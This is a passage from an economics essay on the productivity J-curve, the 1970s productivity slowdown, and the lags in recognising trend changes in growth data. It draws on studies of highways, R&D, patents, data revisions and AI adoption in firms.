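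The method does not show a J-curve for every type of investment. Investors value research and development (R&D) at well above its cost, which suggests a lot of unrecorded capital. But R&D spending has grown steadily for decades, so the two terms of the formula nearly cancel and measured TFP growth is about right. For computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a modest understatement of TFP, which stopped growing once hardware investment slowed. The understatement was largest for software. Software investment had grown faster than the capital stock for most of the period since the 1990s, and the understatement was still widening when their data ended in 2017.

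In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure, after allowing for hardware and software. If the gap built up over 25 years, official TFP growth was too low by about 0.6 percentage points a year on average. The paper's estimates changed between drafts, and the 15.9 percent figure is from the published version.

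Share prices are an unreliable basis for such estimates. A software company may be worth far more than its recorded assets because it has well-organised staff, a near-monopoly, or investors who are too hopeful. If part of the premium reflects market power, the method overstates unrecorded investment. The correction also did not remove the slowdown after 2004. In the 2018 draft it made the slowdown larger, because the understatement had also been large in 1995–2004, when measured growth was fast. Byrne and colleagues had reached a similar result by counting some of the missing investment directly.

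### Too few computers in 1973

The estimates also offer little support for applying the theory to the 1970s. In the 2018 draft, corrected and official TFP do not diverge noticeably until the 1990s, 20 years after the slowdown began and after Solow had made his remark.

Under the formula, measured growth can be too low by at most *v* × *i*, the year's increase in unrecorded spending as a share of output. To account for all of the 1.76-point fall in nonfarm TFP growth in 1973–79, unrecorded spending would have had to rise by at least 1.76 percent of output every year, or by more than 10 percent of output in six years. If firms spent $10 on training and reorganisation for every dollar they spent on computers, their computer spending would have had to rise by more than 1 percent of output over those six years. In the national accounts, it was still less than half of 1 percent of output in 1979.

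At the conference where Hornstein and Krusell presented their paper, Krusell argued that such comparisons miss the electronics inside other equipment, such as machine tools. Their theory covers all business equipment, and spending on that was large enough to matter. But if the explanation relies on all equipment, it needs evidence that equipment in general began to improve faster, and Gordon, whose prices they had used, saw no such acceleration. He thought the oil shocks had distorted the relative price of equipment in the 1970s. When he chose periods to avoid this, the relative price had fallen 3.5 percent a year in 1953–70 and 3.4 percent a year in 1970–93. Krusell conceded that the size and date of the acceleration were hard to pin down, but thought the evidence on balance suggested that it had happened.

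### Why the slump would have lasted two decades

Learning models predict a short slump and then a period of unusually fast growth. Gordon pointed out in 1996 that neither had happened. By his figures, TFP growth in private business was 1.93 percent a year in 1950–72, 0.85 percent in 1972–79 and 0.23 percent in 1979–94, so it slowed further when the models predicted it would speed up. Shortly after he wrote, economists recognised that productivity growth had picked up. The faster growth of 1995–2004 fits the theory, but it came about 15 years later than Hornstein and Krusell's model implies.

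Hornstein and Krusell's second explanation for the long stagnation was that new equipment improves the quality of services in ways that statisticians miss, such as quicker access to a bank account. The resulting measurement error lasts as long as the rapid progress does. In their simulations the error was very small unless they also assumed that firms were shifting from quantity to quality. Gordon added that the mechanism requires recorded capital to grow faster, but growth in capital per hour in private business had slowed.

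The J-curve can account for only a small part of the slowdown, unless firms reorganised on a scale that left no trace in other records. Its effect could have lasted longer if information technology arrived in waves, because firms that had adapted to mainframes would have had to adapt again to personal computers and then to networks, and unrecorded spending would have kept rising. The estimates for software suggest that this can happen. But a longer slump also needs more spending. For the J-curve to explain the whole 1.46-point fall in TFP growth over 1973–87, unrecorded spending would have had to rise by at least a fifth of output in 14 years, which is more than firms spent on all their buildings and equipment.

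### The stock market and wages as evidence

Valerie Ramey, who also commented on the paper, compared learning to use new equipment with changing word processors, when simple jobs such as numbering pages become difficult. She accepted that the effect was real but doubted that it explained the 1970s. A firm should put up with the trouble only if it expects to gain more later, so news of a technology worth adopting should raise share prices at once, even while measured productivity falls. But American shares earned an average real return of −2.1 percent a year in 1973–79, compared with 9.2 percent in 1954–73 and 10.9 percent in 1979–93.

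Ben Bernanke replied that the oil shocks and two serious recessions could have held share prices down while technology improved. Many of the companies that would profit from computers also may not yet have existed or sold shares to the public. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the theory without support from the stock market. They also cast doubt on the J-curve estimates, which treat market value as evidence of unrecorded capital. By that reasoning, the sharp fall in Tobin's *q* after 1973, which Baily attributed to obsolete machines, would mean firms were losing unrecorded capital when, under the theory, they should have been building it.

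Ramey also examined equipment makers' profits, which should have risen relative to other manufacturers' if their technology was improving unusually fast. Instead, the relative profits of machinery makers fell from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s. She suggested that foreign competition had forced them to accept lower margins, which would also make equipment prices fall faster without any change in technology.

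Data on pay support the theory better. Hornstein and Krusell note that wage inequality began to rise sharply in the late 1970s, as it would if firms were competing for skilled people to install new technology. This evidence does not rely on the productivity figures. But inequality kept growing through the 1980s and has other possible causes, such as import competition.

Ramey thought the theory fit the 1980s and 1990s better than the 1970s. This seems right, since share prices, computer spending and the J-curve estimates all support the later period.

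### Observations that would count against the theory

A theory that predicts slow growth first and fast growth later can seem impossible to refute, because it can explain either. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Syverson argues that slow measured growth alongside widespread use of AI would not show that AI has no effect. He adds that the statistics can understate productivity growth for well over a decade. Both statements follow from the theory, but someone who relied on them alone could explain away any figures for a very long time.

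The theory can be tested against more than the growth rate. If it is right, firms should be spending heavily on training, reorganisation and consultants, which surveys or payroll records could show. If unrecorded spending was rising by only 0.1 percent of output a year, it could not explain a one-point fall in annual productivity growth. The theory would also fail to explain a slump that was as deep in industries that hardly used the technology as in those that used it most.

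Timing is another test of the theory. Once firms stop increasing their unrecorded spending, measured growth should rise above true growth, because the capital they have built starts to earn income. In the example, this happens as soon as spending levels off. If firms' spending on AI adoption flattened and their measured productivity growth stayed low for several years, the most likely explanation would be that the investment was poor. The theory assumes that unrecorded investment earns at least a normal return, but firms sometimes reorganise without any benefit.

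Evidence from individual firms is the most useful, because economists can compare firms that adopted a technology with similar firms that did not. They have no similar comparison for the national economy, which also went through an oil shock in the 1970s.

### AI adoption and its place on the curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, applied Solow's paradox to AI. The error rate of the best image-recognition systems fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, but American productivity growth had not recovered from the slowdown of 2004. They considered whether people expected too much of AI, whether the statistics missed its benefits, and whether a few firms were taking most of the gains and wasting resources competing for them. They preferred a fourth explanation, that firms need time to adapt, because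 it allows both the optimism about the technology and the poor productivity statistics to be correct.

The closest evidence on firms comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), in which Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson studied American manufacturing using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of the loss among older factories came from giving up established methods of managing production. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

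This evidence supports the theory more directly than anything from the 1970s, because the losses occurred in the places that adopted the technology. But the later gains were measured among factories that survived, so they leave out some that adopted AI and failed. The data also predate most firms' use of chatbots and coding assistants. A factory that installs AI to control its machines must change far more than an office whose staff start using a chatbot, so the dip may be smaller or shorter elsewhere. Economists also cannot tell from output and input data alone whether a factory's loss is an investment in future skill or a mistake.

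Syverson writes that it is too early to say very precisely where AI is on the J-curve. American output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. AI could be at an early stage, in which true growth is even faster than measured growth, or at a later one, in which returns on past reorganisation push measured growth above true growth. AI could also have little to do with the change. Syverson found that productivity had picked up more in sectors that used AI more, but he could not rule out chance. A weak positive relationship is also hard to interpret because sectors early on the J-curve should show weaker measured productivity growth than others.

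The formula requires *v* and *i*, and nobody has a good estimate of either for AI. If firms' unrecorded spending on adapting to AI rose by half a percent of output in one year, measured TFP growth that year would be up to 0.5 percentage points lower. If the spending then stayed at the new level, this effect would disappear the next year, and measured growth would rise by up to 0.5 points even if AI systems had not improved.

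Developers also replace AI systems much faster than factories replaced motors. If a firm must redesign its procedures whenever a much better model appears, its unrecorded capital loses value quickly, and a larger share of its spending only replaces what it has lost. The benefit would then take longer to appear in output. But a model that needs less careful instruction than the last one reduces what firms have to learn. Economists could find out which effect is stronger by surveying the same firms every year about the hours they spend on training and reorganisation for AI, which was never done for computers.

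## Whether invention slowed in the 1970s

The J-curve theory assumes that technology kept advancing while measured productivity growth fell. The simpler explanation is that invention slowed. If so, the residual was a fair measure of technology in the 1970s, and economists would have some reason to trust it as a measure of AI progress.

"Technology" covers three things that can change independently. The flow of inventions is the number and quality of new products and methods that people develop in a year. The state of the art is the best that anyone can do at a given date. The use of the art is how much of production relies on the best methods, and only this affects output directly.

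Suppose a worker makes 100 units a day with the old method and 120 with the best one, and a tenth of firms switch to the best method each year. Output per worker rises by just under 2 percent a year for ten years and then stops growing, even though nobody has invented anything in that time. If someone invents a method in the tenth year that lets a worker make 200 units, the best method becomes two thirds more productive just as measured growth falls to zero.

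### Gordon's great inventions

Robert Gordon believes something like the first part of this example happened in the United States. In 1988 he and Baily suggested that postwar growth had drawn on "a backlog of innovations and investment opportunities delayed by depression and war", and that firms had used up most of it by the mid-1960s. He repeated the argument in *Productivity and Growth Over the Years at BPEA* (2021), a review of papers from a Brookings journal.

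In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth*, Gordon (2000) found that TFP growth was slow in the late nineteenth century, peaked in 1928–50, and after 1972 returned to about its rate of 1870–91. He attributes this rise and fall mainly to the spread of four clusters of inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, the chemistry behind plastics and medicines, and communications such as the telephone and radio. He thinks these were far more important than information technology.

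Most of these inventions date from before 1940, so Gordon's argument is mainly about the use of existing technology. Once nearly every factory had electric motors and nearly every firm had trucks, the gains from adopting them had to end. Productivity growth could then slow without a fall in the flow of inventions in 1973, as long as the inventions of the previous few decades were less useful than the earlier ones.

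The timing of the slowdown fits Gordon's explanation better than the oil explanation. Growth in output per hour across the whole economy fell from 2.85 percent a year in 1948–65 to 2.11 percent in 1965–70 and 1.43 percent in 1970–80, as it might if a backlog were running down. But Gordon infers the size of the backlog from the productivity figures, so those figures cannot also confirm it.

The slowdown in other countries is also hard to explain by a slowdown in invention. Japanese workers in 1973 produced about half as much per hour as Americans, so Japan still had many American methods to copy. Yet TFP growth fell by 4.5 percentage points in Japan between the 1960s and the 1970s, compared with 2 points in the United States. These are official international figures quoted by Griliches, and they show larger falls than Maddison's.

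Nordhaus reviewed Gordon's later book on the subject for The New York Review of Books. He accepted that growth had slowed substantially, but attributed the slowdown to "one thousand cuts", including the decline of fundamental inventions, energy prices, regulation and the shift to services. He also pointed to an alternative productivity series that shows a sharp drop after 1970 and no special burst of growth in the Depression and the war. A sharp drop is harder to explain by a backlog that runs down slowly.

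### Highways

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found a different one-time gain, from road building. Firms do not own the roads they use, so growth accounting leaves roads out of measured capital, and whatever roads add to output ends up in the residual. Interstate highway construction peaked around 1960 and was largely complete by 1973. The stock of roads grew 4 percent a year before 1973 and 1 percent a year afterwards.

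That roads and productivity slowed together proves little, since a government whose economy is growing fast can afford to build more roads. Fernald (1997), in *Roads to Prosperity?*, found a way to test the direction of cause. Nobody recorded how much each industry used the roads, but there were data on how many cars and trucks each one owned. His equation, in simplified form, is

*a* = *φ* × *m* × *r* + *e*

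Here *a* is an industry's TFP growth, *m* is the share of its value added that goes to vehicles, *r* is the growth of the road stock and *e* is everything else. *φ* measures how strongly output responds to roads compared with vehicles. If roads raise productivity, *φ* is positive, and productivity growth should slow most in industries with many trucks when road-building slows. If governments were instead building roads with the proceeds of growth, there is no reason to expect a larger slowdown in those industries.

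Fernald estimated *φ* at about 22 using data on 29 industries over 1953–89. Vehicles' average share was 1.6 percent, so 1 percent more roads raised productivity by about 0.35 percent. Roads added about 1.4 points a year to productivity growth before 1973 and 0.4 points after. The difference of 1 point is most of the 1.3-point slowdown in these industries. Truck-heavy industries also burn more fuel, so oil prices could have been behind the result, but it hardly changed when he let oil prices affect each industry differently.

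The estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that an extra dollar of roads returned more than $1.30 a year, and if that were still true, the country would need about ten times as many roads. Fernald's answer, in the version published in 1999, was that the interstate system was highly productive but a second one would not be. His data fit this idea but did not prove it, because road growth varied too little after 1973 for him to estimate the later return precisely.

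Roads also cannot explain why the spread of productivity growth rates across industries more than doubled after 1973. If roads explain three quarters of the slowdown and the industries that Nordhaus counted as energy-affected explain two thirds, the two shares add up to more than the whole slowdown. Both estimates include transport, so some of the same slowdown is probably counted in each.

Even if Fernald's effect were half as large, it would be a problem for anyone who infers technological progress from the residual. Trucks and concrete were already old technologies by 1955, yet for two decades the residual included the gains from connecting the country's cities. After 1973 it lost most of those gains, regardless of the pace of invention. Fernald added that computers might have been raising productivity while the contribution of roads was falling, in which case growth would have looked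 flat even if statisticians had counted every benefit of computers.

### Research spending

Research and development (R&D) spending measures the effort put into invention. In the United States, industrial R&D began to fall as a share of national income in the mid-1960s, so the timing seemed right for it to have caused a slowdown five to ten years later. In *R&D and the Productivity Slowdown*, Griliches (1980) asked whether the decline in R&D had caused the slowdown and answered "probably not".

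The effect of research spending on productivity growth was too small to explain the slowdown. Griliches later compared 143 manufacturing industries and found that in 1958–73 an industry that spent an extra 1 percent of its sales on research had TFP growth about 0.33 points faster. At that rate, research spending would have had to fall by an amount equal to 4.4 percent of output to cause the whole 1.46-point drop in nonfarm TFP growth. Total American research spending was under 3 percent of output even at its height in the 1960s. Benefits that spilled over to other industries would raise the return, but even if they doubled it, most research would have had to stop to cause the drop. Research spending also held up in other countries where productivity slowed more than in the United States.

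Research might instead have become less fruitful. Griliches tested this by repeating his calculation for later years. The table gives the gain in annual TFP growth, in percentage points, for each extra 1 percent of sales spent on research.

| | All industries | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–73 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1973–89 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1978–89 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1978–89, with corrected prices | 0.46 | 0.35 |

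The return to research seems to have collapsed if the computer industry is left out, but not if it is included. Computers were the one industry whose price index statisticians had adjusted thoroughly for quality. Griliches made a similar adjustment for semiconductors, corrected drug prices for the arrival of generics, and lowered the computer industry's productivity growth to allow for the better components it bought. With these corrections, the collapse disappeared. They were rough and covered only three industries, but they show how hard it is to tell from measured output alone whether research is failing or the price indexes are poor.

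### Patents

The number of patents granted in the United States peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the decade. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, called the decline a "bureaucratic mirage" because grants rose and fell almost in proportion to the number of examiners at the Patent Office. In 1979 grants plunged because the office had no money to print the patents it had approved. The number of applications, which is a better measure of the flow of inventions, hardly changed.

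Patent applications by Americans fell 11 percent between 1968–71 and 1977–83. Griliches estimated that patented inventions account for at most a quarter of total factor productivity (TFP) growth, or about half a percentage point a year. If the fall in applications reflected an equal fall in invention, it would have lowered TFP growth by about 0.05 percentage points. He calculated that if only a third of the fall was real, economists would need more than seven years of data to detect it.

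The long decline in patents per dollar of research is more worrying. Griliches was not alarmed, because the ratio had been falling since the 1920s, in good times and bad. Companies might have stopped patenting minor ideas, or official deflators might have understated the rise in research costs. But he admitted that rising research costs are hard to distinguish from a shortage of good ideas. If each advance had been getting more expensive for fifty years, his reply explains why the slowdown did not start earlier but does not rule out that good ideas were running out.

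Simple patent counts give a trivial patent the same weight as the telephone. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the text of nine million patents to find the important ones. They divided each patent's similarity to patents of the next ten years by its similarity to those of the previous five, so patents scored high if they differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones. They counted how many of the top-scoring tenth of all patents came from each year, relative to population.

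Their index shows waves of breakthroughs in 1870–80, in 1920–35 and from 1985. None of these falls in the postwar boom, which fits Gordon's idea that the boom drew on older inventions. Breakthroughs were comparatively scarce both in the boom years before 1973, when TFP grew fast, and in the years after, when it hardly grew, so the flow of breakthroughs did not drop when TFP growth did.

The index has weaknesses. It puts pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth, and because Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score, a year in which all patents were better than usual would not stand out. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2012) offers a rival index, which values patents by how share prices move when the government grants them. This index puts the 1960s and early 1970s among the periods of rapid progress, and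 in the paper's estimates innovation explains a significant part of the medium-run fluctuations in TFP. But oil and recession may also have held share prices down in the 1970s, so this index may have some of the same faults as the residual.

### The microprocessor

In 1971 Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, which put the central parts of a computer on one chip. Doctors in London made the first CT scan of a patient's brain that year, and in 1973 biologists in California worked out how to copy genes in bacteria. The patent from the gene work ranks in the top 1 percent of Kelly and colleagues' scores, which are also high for Xerox's 1970s patents for computer graphics and for connecting memory to processors. Yet from 1973 to 1979 TFP in nonfarm business fell slightly.

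Computing is the only field in which economists can track the state of the art through the 1970s without using the productivity residual. On the mainframes that Baily and Gordon compared, the price of a calculation halved about every two years and four months. This price record is the closest 1970s equivalent to an AI test score.

Most firms had no use for a microprocessor until others had built personal computers, software and networks around it, and workers then had to learn to use them. Growth in output per hour across the whole economy rose from 1.50 percent a year in 1980–95 to 2.58 percent in 1995–2004. This surge began 24 years after Intel's 1971 microprocessor, though the statistics may have missed any earlier gains in services.

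Some of the progress in computing reached TFP sooner, through the companies that made the equipment. *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (Lindsey 2015) reports estimates by Jorgenson and two co-authors that industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 percent of postwar output but supplied most of TFP growth after the slowdown of the 1970s. An industry of that size has to raise its TFP by 10 percent a year to add 0.25 percentage points to national TFP growth. Computing was improving that fast, but it was too small a part of the economy to offset weak growth elsewhere.

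### What the residual followed

The productivity residual did not track the flow of inventions in the 1970s. Patent applications and research spending fell too little to explain the slowdown, and breakthroughs had become scarce decades earlier. The residual also did not reflect the state of the art in computing, which advanced quickly throughout.

Nobody has a direct measure of the state of the art for the economy as a whole. Griliches tried adding up past patent applications, including foreign ones, and writing off 15 percent of the total each year. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the result closely paralleled American TFP, and he wondered whether the productivity figures were "not so wrong after all". But two series that both rise and then slow can look alike for unrelated reasons, and Griliches thought the meaning of a patent had changed.

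The productivity residual came closest to measuring the technology in use, but it also reflected the effects of highways, recessions and oil prices. An economist who treated it as a measure of technology alone in 1965 would have credited inventors with some of the gains from new highways. In 1979, the same economist would have concluded that technology had stalled, even though the microprocessor had been introduced eight years earlier.

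Economists still disagree about whether to use the residual to measure innovation. Lindsey calls TFP growth their best measure of the pace of innovation that raises output, while Amar Bhidé, in the same volume, considers the figures basically useless. They also disagree about which period was abnormal. Gordon and Fernald think it was the decades before 1973, so they see the later slow growth as partly a return to normal. Syverson, quoted in Pethokoukis's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns*, guesses that such a large and lasting break had several causes and says it is hard to know how much each one mattered.

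Economists disagree about the size of the productivity gains from computers as much as their timing. The surge of 1995–2004 came late, as Paul David had expected from the history of the electric motor. Gordon expected computers to bring smaller gains than the great inventions had. Growth during the surge stayed below the 2.8 percent a year he gives for the half-century before 1970, and by 2010–19 it had fallen to 0.82 percent.

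## How long it takes to recognise a new trend

Economists now date the start of the American productivity surge to about 1995. Yet in January 1997, official data showed that output per hour had grown only 0.7 percent in 1996, below the average rate of the previous 20 years. In the 1970s, economists took most of the decade to accept that productivity growth had slowed. A new trend is still hard to recognise because utilisation changes with demand, statisticians revise the data for years after first publishing them, and growth fluctuates from year to year for temporary reasons.

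### Estimating utilisation from hours of work

Firms use their workers and equipment less intensively in a recession, which lowers the residual. They keep skilled staff who have little to do, because they will need them later, and stop night shifts that cost extra in wages. Denison's dispute with Norsworthy and colleagues over when the 1970s slowdown began was about the size of this effect.

Nobody records how hard people work or how long machines run across the whole economy. In 2014 John Fernald, who had earlier studied highways, set out a way to estimate both from the average hours of each worker. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, reasons that hiring people and installing machines takes time and money. A firm that suddenly needs more output therefore asks its staff to stay longer and work harder, and runs its machines for more shifts.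 To keep costs down it will do some of each, because relying on only one becomes expensive. Longer hours, which statisticians can observe, are therefore a sign of greater effort and longer machine time, which they cannot. His estimate of the growth of utilisation, *z*, is

*z* = Σ *w* × *b* × *x*

For each industry, *x* is the growth in hours per worker, *b* is the change in utilisation that usually goes with a 1 percent change in hours per worker, and *w* is the industry's weight in the economy. Σ means the sum over all industries. Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth is the residual minus *z*.

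Suppose hours per worker fall by 1 percent in every industry during a recession, and *b* is 1.5 in each. Utilisation then falls by 1.5 percent. If measured TFP falls by 1 percent, adjusted TFP rises by 0.5 percent, so technology improves during the recession.

Fernald acknowledges that the adjusted series is not a pure measure of technology. For example, it assumes that firms cannot charge more than their costs, and the data needed to relax that assumption are available only once a year, after a long delay. The average working week has also changed over the decades in many industries. That slow change does not reflect utilisation, so Fernald has to remove it before he applies the formula, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so.

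Until 2013 John Fernald calculated his utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) series using a statistical filter that kept only the swings in hours per worker that lasted between two and eight years. In 2014 he switched to a filter that removes the slow trend but keeps the quarter-to-quarter movements. *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks* (Kurmann and Sims, 2019) compares the 2007 and 2016 versions of the series over the same quarters, from 1947 to 2007. The two versions' growth rates had a correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. For TFP without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.93. Most of the difference between the two versions came from the new filter.

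The change reversed a finding about how the economy responds to news about future productivity. With the 2007 version of the series, economists found that good news led people to consume more but work less at first. This suggested that such news does not cause ordinary booms, in which consumption and hours worked rise together. With the 2016 version and the same method, both rose, which supported the opposite conclusion.

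Kurmann and Sims then looked for the disturbance that best explains TFP over a long horizon, ignoring TFP's movements in the first few quarters. Both versions of the TFP series gave similar results. After such a disturbance, TFP hardly changes for several quarters and then grows for years, but the numbers of new technology books and new technical standards rise immediately. This is some evidence that other indicators of technology respond before TFP does.

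Average growth was nearly the same in both versions, at 1.49 and 1.42 percent a year. The choice of filter therefore matters little for a trend over several decades, but it can matter a lot when judging the last two or three years.

Official estimates have the same weakness. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, estimates what TFP growth would have been in each year if the economy had been running at normal capacity. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) traced how these estimates changed in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*. The CBO first put the figure at 1.2 percent for both 2008 and 2010. In 2021 it revised the 2008 estimate to about −0.5 percent and the 2010 estimate to 3 percent. Published figures for actual TFP growth in 2010 had always been close to 3 percent, so the CBO must have changed its view, more than a decade later,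 of how far the economy had been from normal capacity.

### How much the data change

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of output per hour within 40 days of the end of each quarter, when some of the data on output are still projections. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) followed the official estimates for all 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015. After five years, the estimate of a quarter's growth had moved by an average of 1.6 percentage points, up or down, while growth averaged about 2 percent. The first estimates explained less than half of the variation in the figures published five years later.

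Quarterly productivity growth is reported as an annual rate, which is about four times the growth over the quarter, so a revision of 1.6 points changes the quarter's growth by about 0.4 points. Nearly all of the revision comes from output, since hours come from employment surveys that are revised less. Early revisions can't be used to predict later ones because they have different causes. In the first months, statisticians replace projections with actual data, and later they mostly change their methods and definitions.

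In 2013, for example, US statisticians began to count research spending and artistic works as investment. This raised GDP in 2011 by 3.1 percent but added only 0.17 percentage points a year to output growth over 1995–2011, because it raised GDP in earlier years too. Growth in individual quarters changed by up to 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Averages over many years are much more reliable than the latest figures.

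Glaser and colleagues treat the estimates as final after five years because the average gap between the first estimate and later ones stops growing by then. But estimates can keep changing without moving further from where they started. *Lessons from the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2010) tracked the official estimate of growth in output per hour over the five years to April 1974, and some of the largest revisions came more than 20 years later. In the annual data that Goto and colleagues used, revisions made more than five years after the first release were about 60 percent as large as all the revisions together.

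TFP figures also arrive later, because they require data on capital. In October 2010, the most recent official figure for TFP in manufacturing was for 2007.

### What forecasters believed at the time

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects estimates that people published at the time, using the data they had, to find out when economists recognised past changes in trend growth. The best source for the 1970s is the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president and publishes a report each January or February. In 1970 it put trend growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year. It lowered this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979.

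By early 1977, three years after the oil embargo, the Council had made just over half of its eventual cut. It made the rest in 1979, the year Denison published his list of causes. Some economists were slower. George Perry, for example, was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977.

Forecasters were also slow to recognise that productivity growth had sped up in the 1990s. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. The Council's estimate rose only from 1.2 percent in 1995 to 1.3 percent in early 1999, then jumped to 2.0 percent in 2000. The average forecast in a survey of professional forecasters was 1.6 percent in 1995, 1.7 percent in 1999 and 2.4 percent in 2000. The CBO moved a little sooner, to 1.8 percent in 1999, but the surge was four years old by then.

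Forecasters were slow partly because the official data were wrong. The table shows percentage growth in output per hour in nonfarm business, as officially estimated in January of different years.

| Data of January | Growth in 1995 | Growth in 1996 | Growth in 1997 | Growth in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.2 | 0.7 | | |
| 1998 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | |
| 1999 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
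| 2004 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

In January 1997, the available data showed two years of below-average productivity growth. Two years later, revisions had more than tripled the growth figure for 1996. Late in 1999, statisticians revised the whole series and changed some of their methods, which raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 and 0.2 points a year for 1995–98. Estimates of the trend jumped a few months later.

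### A rule that reproduces the forecasts

Edge and colleagues found that a simple formula follows these forecasts closely. Each year, the forecaster compares actual growth with the old estimate of the trend and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + *λ* × (actual growth − old estimate)

The fraction *λ* is called the gain. Its best value depends on how much the trend moves compared with how much growth fluctuates around it. If the trend moves a lot, a surprising year probably reflects a change in the trend, and the gain should be large. Edge and colleagues set the gain at 0.115, based on an earlier statistical study of GDP. This value implies that the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth as large as the typical yearly fluctuation, so a forecaster should treat most of any surprise as temporary.

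Suppose trend growth rises from 1.5 to 3 percent and output per hour then grows by exactly 3 percent every year. After one year, the estimate is 1.5 + 0.115 × 1.5, or about 1.67 percent. Each year the remaining gap shrinks to 0.885 of its size, so after *n* years the forecaster has learnt a share of the shift equal to

1 − 0.885ⁿ

The estimate covers 46 percent of the shift after five years, when it is about 2.2 percent, and 71 percent after ten, when it is about 2.6 percent. It takes almost 19 years to cover nine-tenths of the shift.

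The next table compares the rule's figures with the Council's estimates. The Council's estimates cover the whole economy and the rule's figures cover nonfarm business, so small differences between them mean little.

| January | Council's estimate | Rule, data of the time | Rule, data of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
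| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

With the revised data, the rule would have given a trend of 1.9 percent in 1980 instead of 1.4 percent. The data available in the 1970s understated productivity growth, which helped economists notice the slowdown sooner. The data available in the 1990s also understated growth, but this delayed recognition of the surge.

With a larger gain of 0.22, which another study found, the forecaster learns 71 percent of a shift in five years instead of ten, but the estimate overreacts to single years. Using the data available at the time, this gain gives a trend of 2.8 percent in January 1974, 1.3 percent a year later, after the recession began, and 1.9 percent in 1977. The right gain is very uncertain. In one estimate that Edge and colleagues cite, the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain of zero, which would mean that the trend never changes.

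### Policy mistakes while economists were learning

Central banks need an estimate of trend growth to judge how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. If they believe the trend is 2.8 percent when it is 1.5 percent, then after five years they overestimate that capacity by about 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 percent. An economy at full capacity would then seem to have a lot of room to grow.

The Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows how damaging this is. It recommends a higher rate when inflation is above target, and a rate lower by half a point for each percent that output is below capacity. A false shortfall of 6.5 percent would lower the recommended rate by more than 3 points. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) applied the rule to the data that the government published during the 1970s.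 The recommended rates were not very different from actual policy, although many economists had presented the rule as a way to avoid that decade's inflation.

Orphanides and Williams (2003) argue in *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy* that policymakers misjudged the normal level of unemployment for years while trying to steer the economy towards it, which led people to expect higher inflation. These errors are not the only explanation for the inflation of the 1970s. Some economists think policymakers accepted the inflation because they believed it would permanently lower unemployment.

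Slow learning also changes how the economy responds to a new trend. Edge and colleagues simulated a rise in trend growth in a standard model of the economy. When people in the model recognised the rise immediately, interest rates went up, and investment and employment fell sharply. When they learnt about it through the updating rule, investment and employment boomed for years while long-term interest rates rose slowly, much as they did in the late 1990s. Such a boom would raise utilisation, which makes the trend harder to measure.

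In the 1990s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, avoided the reverse mistake of underestimating productivity growth. Daly (2026), who began her career at the San Francisco Fed at the time and is now its president, recalls in *The AI Moment?* that standard models implied interest rates should rise, because unemployment was low and productivity growth looked weak. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, distrusted the official productivity figures because companies were spending heavily on information technology. He looked at detailed industry data and asked executives what they were doing. Shops were using computers to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to avoid driving empty. The Fed waited, and later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995.

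Greenspan was right that official figures understated productivity, but one success is not much evidence for his method. A central banker who was equally sure of this in 1975 would have cut interest rates further and made inflation worse.

### How many years of data a new trend needs

The updating rule gives a best guess at each date. A stricter approach is to ask how long it takes for chance to become an unlikely explanation for a rise in growth. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of yearly growth, its typical distance from its average, is about as large as the shifts in trend of the early 1970s and mid-1990s. The calculation here uses a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

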